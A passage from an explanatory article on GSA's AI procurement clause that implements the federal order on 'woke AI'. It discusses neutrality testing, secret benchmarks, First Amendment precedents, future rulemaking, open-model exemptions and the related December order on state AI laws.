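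Jessica Tillipman, who runs the procurement law programme at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of most references to the principles. She thinks GSA's options were limited while the order stood, and that the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement is "both technically and contractually". The drafts support her view. GSA first required "commercial efforts", then used the word "ensure" and listed forbidden methods, and finally reduced the neutrality duty to a right to test.

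### Civil liberties and the First Amendment

Civil-liberties groups now worry most about that right to test. McSherry objected that "unsolicited ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Officials could also use the phrase to deem some content ideological and refuse to deal with the company responsible. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital rights group, told Will that an administration with a political agenda could interpret even the accuracy wording broadly. But Anex-Ries thought the shorter final version left less room for political abuse than the drafts.

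Secret benchmarks would make this worse. A company that fails can dispute the test's axis, midpoint and choice of views only if it knows them. The March draft let the government keep its benchmarks secret. Under the June draft, according to Pullin and colleagues, the government had to reveal them only when it cited biased AI as its reason for acting against a contractor. That would let a company contest a decision, but not prepare for the test. The easiest precaution would be to make models avoid politics altogether, much as some broadcasters avoided controversy under the Fairness Doctrine.

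Both sides have arguments under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government fund family-planning services on the condition that the funded projects did not counsel patients about abortion. By the same reasoning, the government can presumably choose what kind of chatbot to buy. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court struck down a rule that groups receiving money to fight AIDS had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule controlled what the groups said outside the funded programme.

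A condition on how a model behaves for federal employees applies only within the programme, so it resembles the condition in *Rust*. A condition on the composition of the corpus would also affect what the same model writes for private customers, which would bring it closer to the condition the Court struck down. The reading that the order imposes a duty on the corpus is therefore the hardest to defend constitutionally, and it also has the least support in the text.

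A developer might add that choosing training text is expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social media platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed. An anthology's editor does something similar. The comparison with a corpus is imperfect because, unlike a feed or an anthology, a corpus has almost no readers, and automatic filters choose most of its text. The comparison would be stronger for a small set of fine-tuning examples that staff wrote to give a model a particular outlook.

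The Supreme Court held in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) that the First Amendment can protect independent contractors whom a government drops in retaliation for their speech on public issues. A company that lost a contract after criticising the administration could try to show that a failed neutrality test was a pretext for retaliation. That would be difficult if the test were secret and covered any factor the government chose.

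### Later rulemaking and state laws

GSA's final clause is a class deviation, a change to an agency's purchasing rules that applies before formal rulemaking. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that a formal process will follow, and GSA has promised another round of public comment. Until then the clause stays in force unless GSA withdraws it. The ban on slanting outputs through training data selection could therefore return in a later version, as could the weaker or stronger standards of effort.

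The final clause also defines a "Fully Open Model", whose training data, code and parameters are all public, and exempts such models from some rules on foreign control. Olmo 3 would be an obvious candidate. The exemption is a small advantage, and GSA did not adopt it for political reasons, but outside audits of political content depend on fully open releases. A purchasing rule that gave open models a larger advantage might do more for the study of political bias than a ban that nobody can check.

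Outside procurement, the order most closely related to the one on "woke AI" targets state AI laws. President Trump signed it on 11 December 2025, the date of the OMB memo. It told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. It also criticised a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination on the ground that the law might force models to give false results. GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* describes the two efforts as similar and predicts that states will challenge the December order in court.

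The December order extends the idea of truth-seeking beyond government purchases, but it restricts what states can require and does not require developers to be neutral. Like the procurement order, it addresses outputs. Neither order requires a developer who sells only to private customers to balance a training corpus. A developer who sells to federal agencies and also operates in states with discrimination laws has a harder task, because a state may require tests for demographic bias that a federal official could regard as ideological.
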